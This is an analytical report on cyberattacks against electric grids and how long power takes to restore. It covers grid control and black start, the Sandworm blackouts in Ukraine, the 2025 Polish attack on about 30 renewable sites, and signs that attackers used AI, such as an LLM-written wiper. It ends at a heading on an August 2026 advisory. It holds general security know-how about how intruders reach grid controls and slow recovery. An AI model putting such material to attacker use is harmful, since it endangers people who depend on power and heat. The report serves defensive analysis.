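# AI-assisted cyberattacks on electric grids and the time needed to restore power

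## How a grid is controlled and how power is restored after a blackout

An electric grid is the network of power plants, lines and substations that supplies a region with electricity. Computers monitor and operate most of it, so an intruder who takes over those computers can sometimes cut the power, as hackers did in Ukraine in December 2015. Since then, AI models that can write software and carry out long computing tasks have raised the worry that such attacks will become easier or more harmful. How serious this worry is depends partly on uplift, which is the increase in an attacker's reach, speed, success or harm that comes from using AI. It also depends on how long the power stays off, since a city can cope with a six-hour outage far more easily than one that lasts six weeks. Both are hard to judge without knowing how a grid normally runs and how its operators restore power after a total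 blackout.

### Keeping the grid in balance

High-voltage transmission lines carry electricity from power plants over long distances, and lower-voltage distribution lines take it to homes and businesses. These lines meet at substations, which hold transformers (machines that raise or lower the voltage) and circuit breakers (large switches that connect a line or cut it off). *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (US National Academies, 2017) describes the American grid as a "cyber-physical" system of millions of components, which thousands of entities own, operate and regulate. Because ownership is so divided, restoring power after a blackout requires many companies to act in the right order.

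Power lines store almost no energy, so plants must supply as much power as customers use from one second to the next. The frequency of the alternating current shows whether supply and demand are balanced. It is normally 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. When demand exceeds supply, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency drops; a surplus speeds them up. The inertia of heavy rotating machines resists these changes, which gives operators some time to respond. Most modern wind and solar plants lack this inertia because they connect to the grid through electronics, according to *Electric Grid Blackstart*, a study for the US Energy Department (O'Brien, Cassiadoro et al., 2022).

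If the frequency strays too far from its normal value, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. This can cause a cascading blackout, which spreads because each disconnection overloads or destabilises the rest of the grid. A cascading blackout in India in July 2012 cut off power to about 620 million people.

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. Operators in the control centre, the top level of OT, watch the grid and switch its equipment remotely. Their screens typically refresh with readings from the field every four to six seconds. At the lowest level, small, rugged computers called industrial controllers each run a machine or process, such as a pump, a turbine or a breaker. Protection systems automatically disconnect equipment before a fault damages it. When they work, customers lose power but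 the equipment survives, so a whole country can have a blackout and little to repair afterwards. Protection systems also limit the harm from a bad command, though the National Academies say they provide only "some protection".

### From a break-in to a blackout

A utility also has an office information technology (IT) network for tasks such as email and billing. People use the phrase "attack on the grid" for three different kinds of event.

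A break-in to the office network may expose customer records or interrupt billing, but it does not operate any breakers. Access to OT is more serious because the intruder has reached the systems that monitor or operate equipment, though it may not cause an outage. Barriers between these events still exist but are weaker than they were. O'Brien and colleagues warn that the line between IT and OT is blurring, and that control systems that once had no outside connection now have one.

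Attacks that cause a blackout go through three broad stages. In reconnaissance, the attacker gathers information about the utility and its systems. In intrusion, the attacker gets inside a network and tries to stay there unnoticed. In manipulation, the attacker uses or interferes with the controls so that equipment does something its operators did not intend.

The National Academies found that a breach alone does not give intruders control, because those without detailed knowledge of a system need time to learn how to harm it. They often have that time, as the security company Mandiant reported in 2016 that IT breaches went undetected for 140 days on average. AI could help intruders learn faster, which would leave defenders less time to catch them.

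Defenders can spot odd behaviour more easily on a grid's control network than on an office network, because the traffic is more regular. A household meter, for example, reports on a fixed schedule, in a fixed format, and with a voltage inside a known range. Readings also have to agree with the physics of the lines. A message that breaks these patterns is a sign of a fault or an intruder, though in 2017 the National Academies judged the physical models too slow to check readings as they arrived.

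### Restarting a dead grid

Most large blackouts leave some nearby parts of the grid running. Operators can then use power from a neighbouring grid to start their own plants and restore the blacked-out area from its edges inwards, which is usually the quickest way. If no outside power is available, they need a black start, which is harder because they must restart the grid from power plants that can start without outside electricity. PJM is the company that coordinates the transmission grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C. Its restoration manual (PJM, 2026) calls for a plan that does not depend on neighbouring systems, a lesson from the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada.

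Operators begin by finding out which plants have stopped, which lines are dead, whether any equipment is broken and, if possible, what caused the collapse. The cause matters because switching a faulty line back on can black out the parts of the grid they have just restored.

Then come the black-start plants. Nearly all power plants consume electricity in order to make it, for pumps, fans, fuel handling and cooling, and the amounts differ widely. O’Brien and colleagues give these figures:

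| Type of plant | Power needed to start, as a share of capacity | Time to start |
|---|---|---|
| Hydropower | 0.5–1% | Under 1 hour, at best 10 minutes |
| Gas turbine, simple | 1.5–2% | 30 minutes hot, 1 hour cold |
| Gas turbine with added steam turbine | 1.5–2% | 1–4 hours hot, 8–12 hours cold |
| Coal or oil | 7–8% | 12 hours hot, 24 hours cold |
| Nuclear | 7–8% | Several days |

By these figures, a 600-megawatt coal plant needs more than 40 megawatts of outside power to start, while a hydropower station needs little more than a small generator and an open valve. Gas turbines make up about 60 per cent of the registered black-start units in North America, and hydropower makes up 37 per cent.

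Next, operators energise lines from the first plant to others, so that each can start the next. Nuclear stations are among the first to receive power, for safety, because they need it to keep cooling the reactor after it has shut down. PJM aims to supply them within four hours. A nuclear unit cannot restart until it has two independent outside supplies and a steady grid, so for some time customers have to get their power from other plants.

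Early in restoration, the grid is easily disturbed. A long line with few customers on it tends to push the voltage up, sometimes far enough to damage equipment, and every change in demand noticeably affects a small group of generators. Operators therefore reconnect load (the customers' demand) in small blocks, partly to serve people and partly to steady the system. They give priority to hospitals, water pumping, emergency services and the grid's own substations. A common guideline for this stage limits each block to 5 per cent of the generation then running, which is 50 megawatts when 1,000 megawatts are running.

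After a long outage, each block of load also draws more power when it is reconnected than it did before. Refrigerators, heaters and air conditioners that normally run at different times all switch on at once. Engineers call this cold-load pickup, and the extra demand can last from several minutes to a few hours. Reconnecting too large a block can lower the grid's frequency enough to black out everything restored so far.

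Britain's grid operator, NESO, has modelled how this step affects restoration time. In modelling for its *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*, a consultation draft, adding a block of demand every ten minutes in all regions improved restoration times by about a third compared with existing capability. Reducing the share of blocks that fail from one in 20 to one in 100 shortened the time to restore 60 per cent of demand by 24 per cent. The results rely on assurances from the distribution companies that they can switch that fast. They suggest that a grid with plenty of working power plants can still be slow to reconnect its customers.

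Usually several black-start plants start up at the same time in different places, and each supplies a growing island, a section of working grid not connected to the rest. Operators then join the islands. Before closing a connection, they bring the smaller island's frequency into line with the larger one's and match the voltages as closely as they can. The combined grid can absorb bigger shocks, so operators can restore power to the remaining customers faster. They then reconnect to neighbouring grids and return to normal operation.

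### What the restart depends on

Each of these steps requires people in different places to work together. To add a single block of customers, for example, the control centre, a substation crew and power plant staff have to coordinate their actions and tell one another what happened. They also need accurate information. The assessment depends on reliable readings, and operators must know which breakers are open to build a route to the next plant. To join islands, they need accurate frequency readings from both sides. The control centre's computers normally supply most of this information, but a cyberattack may have made them unavailable.

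Staff from FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, asked eight grid companies how they would restore power without remote monitoring and control (FERC, 2017). All eight said they could do it. Crews would drive to the substations, read the instruments, operate switches by hand and report by phone or radio. Some control rooms would track progress with coloured pins on paper diagrams.

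Restoring power without working computers takes more time and labour. Most of the eight companies expected traffic to delay their crews, and one had arranged for helicopters. Substations seldom have food, water or toilets for a long stay. Their backup batteries typically last at least eight hours. All eight companies thought a full restoration might take more than a day even with working computers, and longer without them. Ordinary mobile networks may be overloaded, and satellite phones may run short of capacity. NESO warns that mobile phones and landlines may work only briefly after a national blackout.

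There are reasons to be somewhat skeptical of the eight companies' confidence. FERC picked companies with a reputation for competence and experience of blackouts or severe storms, and it relied on their documents and interviews. Nobody can rehearse a full black start on a live grid without first shutting it down. The scenarios FERC lists also involve systems that are missing or only partly working. Screens that stay on but show false readings are a different problem, because operators must notice that something is wrong and then decide which readings to believe.

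Stamber, Arguello and colleagues (2022) note in *Optimal Electric Grid Black Start Restoration Subject to Threats* that models used to plan restoration often assume operators can see and control the whole grid, which may not be true after a cyberattack. Their model, built at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, adds a simulated operator who knows only what a console shows and has to respond when the grid doesn't behave as planned.

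### Restoration time and full recovery

Restoration time runs from the loss of supply until customers have power again. Because power returns in stages, a single figure can mislead, and it helps to know the share restored at each point. For example, the UK government requires the grid operator to be able to restore 60 per cent of demand in each region within 24 hours and all of it within five days, with arrangements in place by 31 December 2026. These are planning targets for a total shutdown, not forecasts for any particular blackout.

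Full recovery comes later, when the owners have replaced damaged equipment and trust remote control again. A utility can have every customer reconnected and still be sending crews out to work breakers by hand, which leaves it short of staff, slow to react and less able to handle a second attack. The time between reconnecting customers and full recovery can range from hours to years, depending on what the attack or accident damaged.

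When a blackout leaves equipment undamaged, operators can restore power by restarting it, which takes from hours to about a day. O'Brien and colleagues list 12 hours for the Indian blackout of 2012, 12 for Italy in 2003 and four for Turkey in 2015. The Iberian blackout of April 2025 also left equipment undamaged. Full recovery follows soon after power is restored because there is little left to repair.

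If the equipment is sound but operators cannot trust the control systems, they can still restore power by hand, over perhaps one to several days. Cleaning the control systems takes longer. Specialists have to search every connected device for malicious software, rebuild the infected ones from clean copies, and test them before reconnecting them. The National Academies found in 2017 that this work had no settled routine and that most utilities probably lacked staff who had done it on a large scale. Outside experts are of limited use at first because one utility's control system may have little in common with another's. Doubt about the cause can also delay the return of power. FERC's companies said that after a cyber event they might keep restored islands apart until they knew the problem would not recur, so that a new failure would take down only one island.

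The longest outages follow the destruction of heavy equipment. Crews rebuild fallen lines and poles quickly, but large transformers can take months or years to replace. If enough transformers fail together, restoration may stall, leaving some customers with rationed power or none. NERC uses the term "severe event" for an emergency so catastrophic that "complete restoration of electric service is not possible". Damage to both equipment and controls is worse still, because crews must find the broken parts without the instruments that would normally show them.

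Much of the disagreement over grid cyberattacks is about which of these situations an attack would produce. An attacker who opens breakers causes an outage that lasts hours. To cause one that lasts months, the attacker would have to destroy, in many places, equipment that protection systems are designed to protect.

### Comparing outages by person-days

Blackouts of different sizes and lengths can be compared in person-days without power. This is the number of people affected multiplied by the number of days they go without power. A six-hour blackout (a quarter of a day) in a city of one million comes to 250,000 person-days, as does a ten-day blackout in a town of 25,000.

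Restoring power in stages reduces the total number of person-days without it. If 100,000 people lose power, half of them for one day and half for three, the total is 200,000 person-days, compared with 300,000 if everyone had lost it for three days. Published figures usually include only the number of people affected and the overall duration, so totals calculated from them are upper limits. By this calculation, the 2012 blackout in India amounted to at most 310 million person-days, and the February 2021 cold-weather outage in the United States, which affected 4.5 million people over four days, amounted to at most 18 million.

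By this measure the Indian blackout was about 17 times larger than the Texas one, but the Texas blackout was more dangerous. A researcher told Sandia Lab News in *Restoring power to the grid* that people in Texas died because they had no heat. A day without power is worse when it is the fourth in a row, and worse still in freezing weather. A person-day total weights every day equally, so a comparison also has to give the length of each outage.

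## Ukraine, 2015 to 2022: blackouts caused by hackers that lasted hours

Hackers have caused three publicly known blackouts in Ukraine, in December 2015, December 2016 and October 2022. Another attempt failed in April 2022. Investigators attribute all four attacks to Sandworm, a group that works for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The attacks are the main real-world evidence for the view that hackers can turn the power off but cannot keep it off for long.

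### December 2015: three distribution companies

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three regional distribution companies and disconnected their substations. The attacks began within 30 minutes of one another and cut off about 225,000 customers, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA based on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, reports that one company lost 30 substations for three hours. Lee and Conway, who both helped to investigate the attack, put the total for all three companies at more than 50 substations in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*.

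*Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the blackout lasted less than six hours in most places. Six hours without power for 225,000 customers is about 56,000 customer-days. A customer is often a household, so the total in person-days may be two or three times higher. India's 2012 blackout would still be roughly two thousand times larger. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021), an article on Russian cyber operations in Ukraine, puts the lost supply at about 0.015 per cent of the country's daily energy consumption.

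Conditions also made the outage easier to bear. Temperatures rose above 10°C in much of the country that day, compared with a December average of about −2°C in Kyiv. Sobczak and Behr add that people in the affected areas were accustomed to power cuts, and that hospitals and important government buildings had backup generators.

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia almost immediately. The US government did not formally name Russian state hackers in CISA's alert until July 2021.

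### Why the power came back in hours

The attackers had tried to prevent a quick recovery. They disabled computers and communications equipment that the companies normally used to restore power remotely, and a flood of calls kept one company's customers from reporting outages.

The companies got round this by abandoning remote control and sending staff to the substations to switch the equipment by hand. Lee and Conway credit operators who "still knew how to run things manually" and had long practice in dealing with lightning strikes and broken equipment. Much of the work of restoring power was familiar to them, although the cause of the outage was new.

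Restoration was also easier because the attack hit the companies that deliver power locally, while the power plants and high-voltage lines that supply them stayed in service. Crews therefore had live lines to reconnect to and did not need a black start. The switching equipment still worked when operated on site, so no one had to wait for a new transformer. The remaining task was mostly to get enough trained people to some 50 substations.

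### Months without normal remote control

Full recovery took far longer than restoring power. Two months after the attack, CISA reported that all three companies were still running under "constrained operations". In July 2016, Sobczak and Behr wrote that the worst-hit companies had spent months in "manual mode" because they could not trust their networks. Lee and Conway say that the companies lost their automation for almost a year, more than a thousand times as long as the blackout.

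Lee and Conway therefore object to treating the six-hour figure as a defensive success. The utilities had planned for equipment failures, but not for an intruder operating working equipment. SANS and the information-sharing centre rated the attack's effect on the national power system as low, but thought the companies would probably rate the attack as high or critical.

Damaged control devices were one reason recovery was slow. SANS and E-ISAC advised utilities to consider how many spares they would need and to practise rebuilding control computers from clean copies. They also recommended preparing to run the grid as separate islands if some devices could not be replaced quickly. These measures would have shortened the full recovery, though they would not have prevented the blackout.

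### December 2016: a shorter blackout with a larger aim

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, a transmission substation north of Kyiv stopped supplying power. This cut about 200 megawatts, a fifth of the capital's night-time consumption, according to UNIAN's *Ukraine probes suspected cyberattack on Kyiv power grid*. The national grid company, Ukrenergo, switched the equipment to manual operation and began restoring supply after 30 minutes. It finished within an hour and a quarter, its head, Vsevolod Kovalchuk, said in Interfax-Ukraine's *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region* (2016). Maschmeyer attributes the quick response partly to lessons Ukrenergo had learned from the attack a year earlier.

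Estimates of the number of people affected vary widely. *Ukrainian Power Company "99% Certain" Blackout Result of Cyber Attack* (Tucker, 2016) gives 100,000 to 200,000. Maschmeyer says the lost power was enough for around 600,000 households, but this figure is converted from megawatts, not counted. The article's figure for Ukrainian consumption, 3.2 megawatt-hours per person a year, gives about 560,000 people. Even 560,000 people would amount to less than 30,000 person-days, because the outage was so short.

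Kovalchuk told Tucker he was "99 percent" certain the blackout was deliberate. The Ukrainian security firm ISSP later linked it to the 2015 attack, according to UNIAN's *Ukraine power cut was cyberattack*. Maschmeyer attributes both to Sandworm.

Lee and Conway say that work which took 20 people 45 minutes in 2015 could now run in 45 seconds, because the group had turned its expertise into software. The attackers gained this speed without AI. The blackout that followed was still shorter than the first, so the time needed to cut the power had little to do with how long it stayed off.

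Dragos, the industrial security company that Lee runs, later concluded that the 2016 attackers had tried and failed to cause lasting physical damage. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, quotes its finding that the outage might have lasted "months or longer" if equipment had broken. According to the same passage, it is unclear whether the plan would have worked even without the attackers' mistakes, since transmission grids have other safeguards. In an earlier report, which Maschmeyer cites, Dragos had referred to "a few days of outages" from a coordinated attack on several sites.

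There is stronger evidence that the attackers meant to break equipment than that repairs would have taken months. Investigators could examine the software the attackers left behind and infer its purpose. They can only estimate how much equipment it would have broken and how long repairs would have taken, because the damage never happened. Maschmeyer attributes the failure to a basic error. Volodymyr Styran, a Ukrainian security expert interviewed for the article, said the hackers were "just people" who had made similar mistakes before.

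### 2022: attacks during a war

Sandworm tried again in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion, with an improved version of its 2016 software. That attempt failed, according to The Record's *Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes* (2023), so it provides no evidence on restoration times.

The group succeeded on 10 October 2022. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) describes an unplanned outage at a Ukrainian energy organisation on the same day that Russian missiles struck infrastructure across the country. The investigators' company, Mandiant, responded to the incident and attributed it to Sandworm. Two days later the attackers released a wiper, software that destroys data so that machines stop working, in the organisation's office network. It did not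 reach the system that ran the substations.

Mandiant did not disclose where the outage happened, how many people it affected or how long it lasted. Nathan Brubaker, one of the investigators, told The Record that the company could not separate the cyberattack's effects from those of the missile strikes. The strikes hit the same city and led to emergency shutdowns lasting several hours. The attack confirms that hackers could still cut power in 2022, but it is not evidence that the outage was short.

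It is also unclear whether the hackers and the missile forces worked together. Proska and colleagues found that the attack may have been ready up to three weeks earlier, which suggests that the group was waiting for a particular moment, but they did not have enough evidence to establish coordination. The lesson for defenders is more certain, because Ukraine's cybersecurity agency said that the main weakness was poor separation between the office network and OT.

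### How long the attackers prepared

Maschmeyer counts 19 months of preparation for the 2015 blackout, starting with emails to utility staff in May 2014. The hackers took about five months to get from the office computers to the control systems, then another 14 to learn how to operate them. Ukraine's energy ministry said the hackers had been inside the networks for at least six months, according to Claims Journal's *Ukraine Power Grid Hack Was Sophisticated* (2016).

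Maschmeyer gives 31 months for the 2016 attack. That count appears to start with the same emails in May 2014, so it includes the time spent on the first blackout. The additional work took 12 months.

By 2022 the group was much quicker. The earliest traces of it that Mandiant found in the victim's network date from June, about four months before the outage. Mandiant estimated that the part of the attack aimed at the grid controls took as little as two months to develop. It never found out how the hackers got in, so the whole operation may have taken longer.

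These figures are a baseline for judging whether AI helps attackers, but they also make that help harder to demonstrate, because preparation time fell from 19 months to about four with no reported use of AI. By then Sandworm had been studying Ukrainian power companies for eight years, and its later attacks had fewer disruptive parts than those of 2015 and 2016, according to Proska and colleagues. If an experienced group prepares an attack in four months today, that alone is not a sign that AI helped. It would be much stronger evidence if a group with no history of attacking grids did the same.

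The attackers' long preparation also gave the defenders chances to stop the attack. Maschmeyer reports that all the companies blacked out in 2015 had discovered the intrusion months earlier, and that none reported it or acted on it. Faster attackers would leave less time for discovery, but more time would not have helped these companies unless they had acted on what they found.

### Are cyber blackouts always short?

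In 2012 the US National Research Council judged that cyberattacks were "unlikely to cause extended outages", though they could worsen the damage from a physical attack. Campbell (2016) repeated this view to a congressional committee four months after the first Ukrainian blackout, in *Blackout! Are We Prepared to Manage the Aftermath of a Cyber-Attack*. The attacks since then are consistent with this view but are only weak evidence for it.

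Only two of the blackouts have a published length. If one in four such attacks caused an outage lasting weeks, two independent attacks would still both cause short outages 56 per cent of the time. These two were not independent, since the same group carried them out in the same country a year apart. There may also be other cases, as *The Staying Power of Ukrainian Lights* (Jermalavičius, Rõigas and colleagues, 2025) warns that some attacks on Ukraine's energy sector have probably never become public.

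The targets were also small. Neither attack caused a cascading blackout, so neither showed how long operators would take to restart a grid that had completely lost power while they were locked out of its controls. Crews could reach 50 substations in an evening, but not necessarily 500, especially if the mobile networks had also failed.

Ukraine's staffing was another advantage that other countries may lack. Jermalavičius and colleagues found that Ukrainian grid companies had kept employing their own technicians while much of the industry was outsourcing them. During the war, those crews often repaired damage several times faster than peacetime rules required. SANS and E-ISAC warned in 2016 that the same attack methods would work elsewhere, though the effects might differ. Knake, in *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, reported that most experts thought American utilities would find manual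 operation difficult.

It is also hard to know how much harm the attackers wanted to do. Styran told Sobczak and Behr that the 2015 attack looked like a demonstration or a field test, and that anyone trying to do serious harm would have chosen different targets. If so, the length of that blackout is weak evidence of what the group could have done. In 2016, by contrast, the attackers apparently wanted lasting damage but did not achieve it. Since 2022 Russia has also had a more reliable way to cause such damage. Its missile and drone campaign had deprived Ukraine of more than half of its pre-invasion generating capacity by early summer 2024, according to Jermalavičius and colleagues.

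The failures may have been more than bad luck. Maschmeyer argues that hackers must trade off speed, the intensity of the effect and control over it, because they depend on systems that other people designed and run. An attack that aims for greater damage therefore takes longer to prepare and is more likely to go wrong. The 2016 operation fits this pattern, since it took longer to prepare and had a more ambitious aim but achieved less.

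This is a better reason to expect short blackouts than the two durations are, because it explains why they would be short. But the trade-off weakens if unfamiliar control systems become easier to understand. For the 2015 attack, understanding the system took 14 of the 19 months, and AI tools seem most likely to shorten that part of the work.

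## Poland, December 2025: thirty energy sites attacked without a blackout

On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants, and a manufacturing company in Poland. They damaged some equipment beyond repair and cut off remote control of the farms, but no customer lost electricity or heat. The case shows that a grid can keep running without some of the computers that manage it. In Ukraine in 2015, by contrast, distribution companies lost control of their grids and their customers lost power at the same time.

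### What the attackers damaged

Most of the targets were small wind and solar farms. Each farm feeds electricity into the local grid through a substation that usually has no staff, and the distribution company monitors and operates the substation remotely. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber incident response team, the attackers damaged the controllers used for this remote operation. The distribution companies lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity.

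CERT Polska found that in two cases the attackers also disabled protection system devices. But the attack did not affect generation or transmission equipment at the sites, according to the security company Dragos, whose findings appear in Zero Day's *Attack Against Poland's Grid Disrupted Communication Devices at About 30 Sites*.

The largest target was a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The attackers had stolen information from the plant beforehand, and on 29 December they tried to erase the data on its computers with wiper malware. Security software stopped the wiper after it had started running on more than 100 machines, and a second attempt the same day also failed. The plant kept supplying heat. CERT Polska traced suspicious activity in the plant's network back to March 2025 but could not confirm that the same group was behind both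 that activity and the December attack.

The manufacturer had no connection to the energy companies, and CERT Polska thinks the attackers chose it because they had the opportunity. The agency compares the whole campaign to arson, since the attackers demanded no ransom and wanted only to destroy. They struck during snowstorms and cold weather, when a loss of heating would have been dangerous.

### The plant where a turbine stopped

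The second heat and power plant is much smaller, serving about 50,000 residents, and the attack on it became public only in August 2026. Its steam turbine and the system that treats water for the plant stopped at about seven in the morning, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. This is the only attack that day known to have interrupted generation.

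Staff began restoring the equipment about half an hour later, using backups of the controllers' programs. The intruders remained in the network until after ten. CERT Polska describes the outage as short, without giving its length, and says customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

The staff did all this without knowing they were under attack. Maintenance was under way at the plant, so they assumed a contractor's mistake had caused the stoppage, which they reported for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the attacks elsewhere that day. Prime Minister Donald Tusk had mentioned attacks on two such plants by mid-January, in the Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026), but investigators needed more than three months to work out what had happened at the smaller one.

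The recovery was one reason for the delay, because resetting the controllers and loading the backups shortened the outage but also erased the records that would have shown what the attackers did. This was probably the right choice for a plant that heats homes in December. The wrong diagnosis was a bigger risk, because staff who blame a contractor have no reason to look for an intruder who could stop the turbine again. CERT Polska advises reporting unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. Martin points out in The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* that this goes further than the European Union's cybersecurity rules require.

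### Why the power stayed on

When communications fail, most industrial devices stay in their last known state, Kovacs explains, so the wind farms kept supplying power, but nobody could adjust it remotely. Dragos said it is unclear whether the attackers tried to operate any equipment or wanted only to disable communications, according to The Record's *Cyberattack on Poland’s power grid hit around 30 facilities, new report says*.

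CERT Polska warns that the attackers' level of access created a risk of disrupting generation at the farms. It adds that the Polish power system would have remained stable under that day's conditions even if all 30 farms had stopped together.

The limited capacity of the affected sites helps explain why there was no blackout. They could produce about 1.2 gigawatts, or roughly 5 per cent of the country's output, according to ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* (2026), a bulletin based on press coverage of Dragos's findings. The same 1.2 gigawatts is 4 per cent of the record 30 gigawatts that Polish plants reached two weeks later. Both percentages probably overstate the power at risk, because wind and solar farms usually produce less than their capacity.

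Poland's grid also had a good deal of inertia, which slows any fall in frequency. Defence Connect's *It could happen here* calls the country lucky because more than half of its grid runs on coal and lignite, while renewables supply about a quarter of its electricity. The attackers did not reach the high-voltage transmission network, which connects Poland to the rest of continental Europe, whose generators would have helped cover a shortfall. A smaller or more isolated grid that relied mainly on wind and solar power would have been less able to absorb the same loss.

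### How close Poland came to a blackout

Polish ministers gave conflicting accounts. Digital affairs minister Krzysztof Gawkowski said the country had come "very close to a blackout", as quoted in The Record's *Poland says it repelled major cyberattack on power grid, blames Russia*. Two days later Tusk said the attack had never threatened the transmission network or anything else that keeps the whole system safe. CERT Polska's finding on the 30 farms supports Tusk, at least on the risk of a national blackout.

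A local outage is harder to rule out. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* says the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity in midwinter, but gives no calculation. The large plant has close to that many heat customers, and The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* describes the same half a million people as at risk of losing their heating. Some official statements may therefore have described a threat to heating as a threat to electricity.

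If 500,000 people had lost power for six hours, as in Ukraine in 2015, the outage would have totaled 125,000 person-days. Several days without heating in freezing weather could have done more harm than one would expect from that total, but the wiper did not get far enough for anyone to know whether it could have stopped the heat supply.

### Many small generators

Dragos expects more attacks of this kind. Its *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* calls the campaign the first major coordinated attack on distributed energy resources, the many small generators that countries are adding to their grids. These sites are spread over a wide area and depend on remote connections. Their owners' tight budgets often limit spending on security, and many sites are too small for the rules that regulators wrote for large power stations. In Poland the sites averaged about 40 megawatts,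 well below a typical coal plant.

Standard designs add to the problem. If an owner sets up dozens of farms the same way, an attack that works at one may work at the others. The risk to the grid then depends less on the size of each farm than on how many share a weakness, and rules that exempt small sites do not account for this.

According to Dragos, the attackers could have caused real disruption if they had known more about how individual sites were set up, or had gained similar access to many more sites at once. ThaiCERT passes on a warning that a sudden loss of enough generation could make the frequency unstable and, in an extreme case, start a cascading blackout. Dragos sells security services to energy companies, so it has a commercial interest in such warnings. The physics is sound, but the warning does not specify how large the loss would have to be, and the Polish figures show that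 5 per cent was not enough. Coordinating an attack across many more sites would also be difficult.

### How long remote control was lost

Neither CERT Polska's two reports nor Dragos's public summary gives the time when the farms regained remote control. The damage suggests that it varied from site to site. Phil Tonkin of Dragos told Kovacs that there was now a process for repairing the controllers, but that some were too badly damaged to restore in the field. For those, the wait would have depended on whether the owner had a spare. The attackers had also changed other devices, which CERT Polska thinks was meant to slow the repairs.

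This gap makes the Polish case less useful as evidence about recovery. The three Ukrainian companies went months without normal remote control after their 2015 blackout. The Polish farms may have recovered in days, or they may also have taken months. Few people outside the industry had a reason to ask, because the power stayed on.

The loss of remote control would have mattered more if the grid had collapsed for another reason during the repairs. A wind farm that nobody can adjust remotely could destabilize the grid's frequency early in a black start, so operators would probably have left these farms disconnected until crews reached them.

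The attack caused no outage, but the attackers may have wanted to slow recovery from one. Zero Day's *Cyberattack Targeting Poland’s Energy Grid Used a Wiper* reports that the Slovak security company ESET obtained a copy of the wiper and said it was aimed at office systems that would have helped with recovery after an outage. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 had tried to slow restoration.

### Disagreement over who was responsible

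Tusk blamed groups directly linked to the Russian services. Analysts disagree about which service it was.

ESET attributed the attack with medium confidence to Sandworm, the Russian military intelligence group behind the Ukrainian blackouts. Dragos attributed it with moderate confidence to a group it calls Electrum, which overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska instead pointed to a group known as Static Tundra, Berserk Bear or Dragonfly. In July 2026 the UK and the EU's member states attributed the attack to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service, which is separate from military intelligence.

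The analysts relied on different evidence. CERT Polska studied the servers and routers the attackers used and found that they largely matched those of Static Tundra. ESET compared the wiper and the attackers' methods with earlier Sandworm operations in Ukraine. CERT Polska also saw similarities to Sandworm's software but considered them too general to prove anything, and it could not determine whether Sandworm had taken part. ESET maintained its view in its report on the period to March 2026, according to the Polish article *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę*.

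The FSB now looks the more likely culprit, because the governments reached their conclusion months after the companies did and may have had unpublished intelligence. The two groups could also have worked together or shared tools, though CERT Polska found no firm evidence of this.

Which group carried out the attack affects how relevant it is to AI-assisted attacks. Sandworm had been attacking power grids for ten years. Static Tundra had a known interest in energy companies, but this was the first destructive attack publicly linked to it. If Static Tundra was responsible, it made a large jump from spying to damaging 30 sites in one day. AI help is one possible explanation, but the group's own experience may be enough to explain it, since public reports had already credited the group with the ability to attack industrial devices.

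### Signs of AI use

CERT Polska found one sign of AI use, in the wiper used at the manufacturer. It concluded that a large language model probably wrote much of the program, based on differences in style within the code and nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. The part it attributes to AI ran more slowly than a simpler version would have. If AI helped the attackers, it probably did so by saving them some work, since the result was no better than what they could have written themselves.

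Neither of CERT Polska's reports mentions the use of AI against the wind and solar farms or the two heat and power plants. Some of the damage at the farms was automated, but that does not require AI. Sandworm automated much of its 2016 attack on Kyiv without it. This lack of evidence does not rule out AI, because the attackers destroyed many of the records, and using AI to study equipment or plan the attack might have left no trace on the victims' computers.

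The intruders began exploring the smaller plant's network on 18 December and stopped its turbine 11 days later. Before the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, hackers had been inside the power companies' networks for at least six months. The two periods are not fully comparable, because the attackers in Poland had already broken into other energy sites, and briefly stopping one turbine is much easier than blacking out parts of three regions. The difference fits Maschmeyer's argument that hackers achieve less when they work faster. A short preparation time is therefore weak evidence of AI help when the damage is small and brief.

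## Attacks of 2026 in which AI tools were used or suspected

In two cases made public in 2026, investigators found that attackers had used AI against industrial equipment or in trying to reach it. Neither case caused a known outage. Other attackers that year disrupted American water systems and shut down a small British power plant. News reports often mentioned these attacks alongside the AI cases, but the official statements about them contain no evidence that the attackers used AI.

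| Case | Effect | Duration | Attribution | Evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparations against US industrial controllers | No outage reported | Under way in August 2026 | None | Statement by five US agencies |
| Mexican water utility | Office network breached, controls not reached | January to February 2026 | Attacker unknown | The attacker's own files |
| US water systems | Pressure loss, flooding, boil-water notices | Not published | None at first, later linked to Iran | None published |
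| British power plant | One small plant shut down | Four days in July 2026 | None official; press reports blame Iran | None published |
| Iranian campaign against water and energy | Some disruption, safety functions disabled | Since at least March 2026 | Iran | None published |

### The August 2026 advisory

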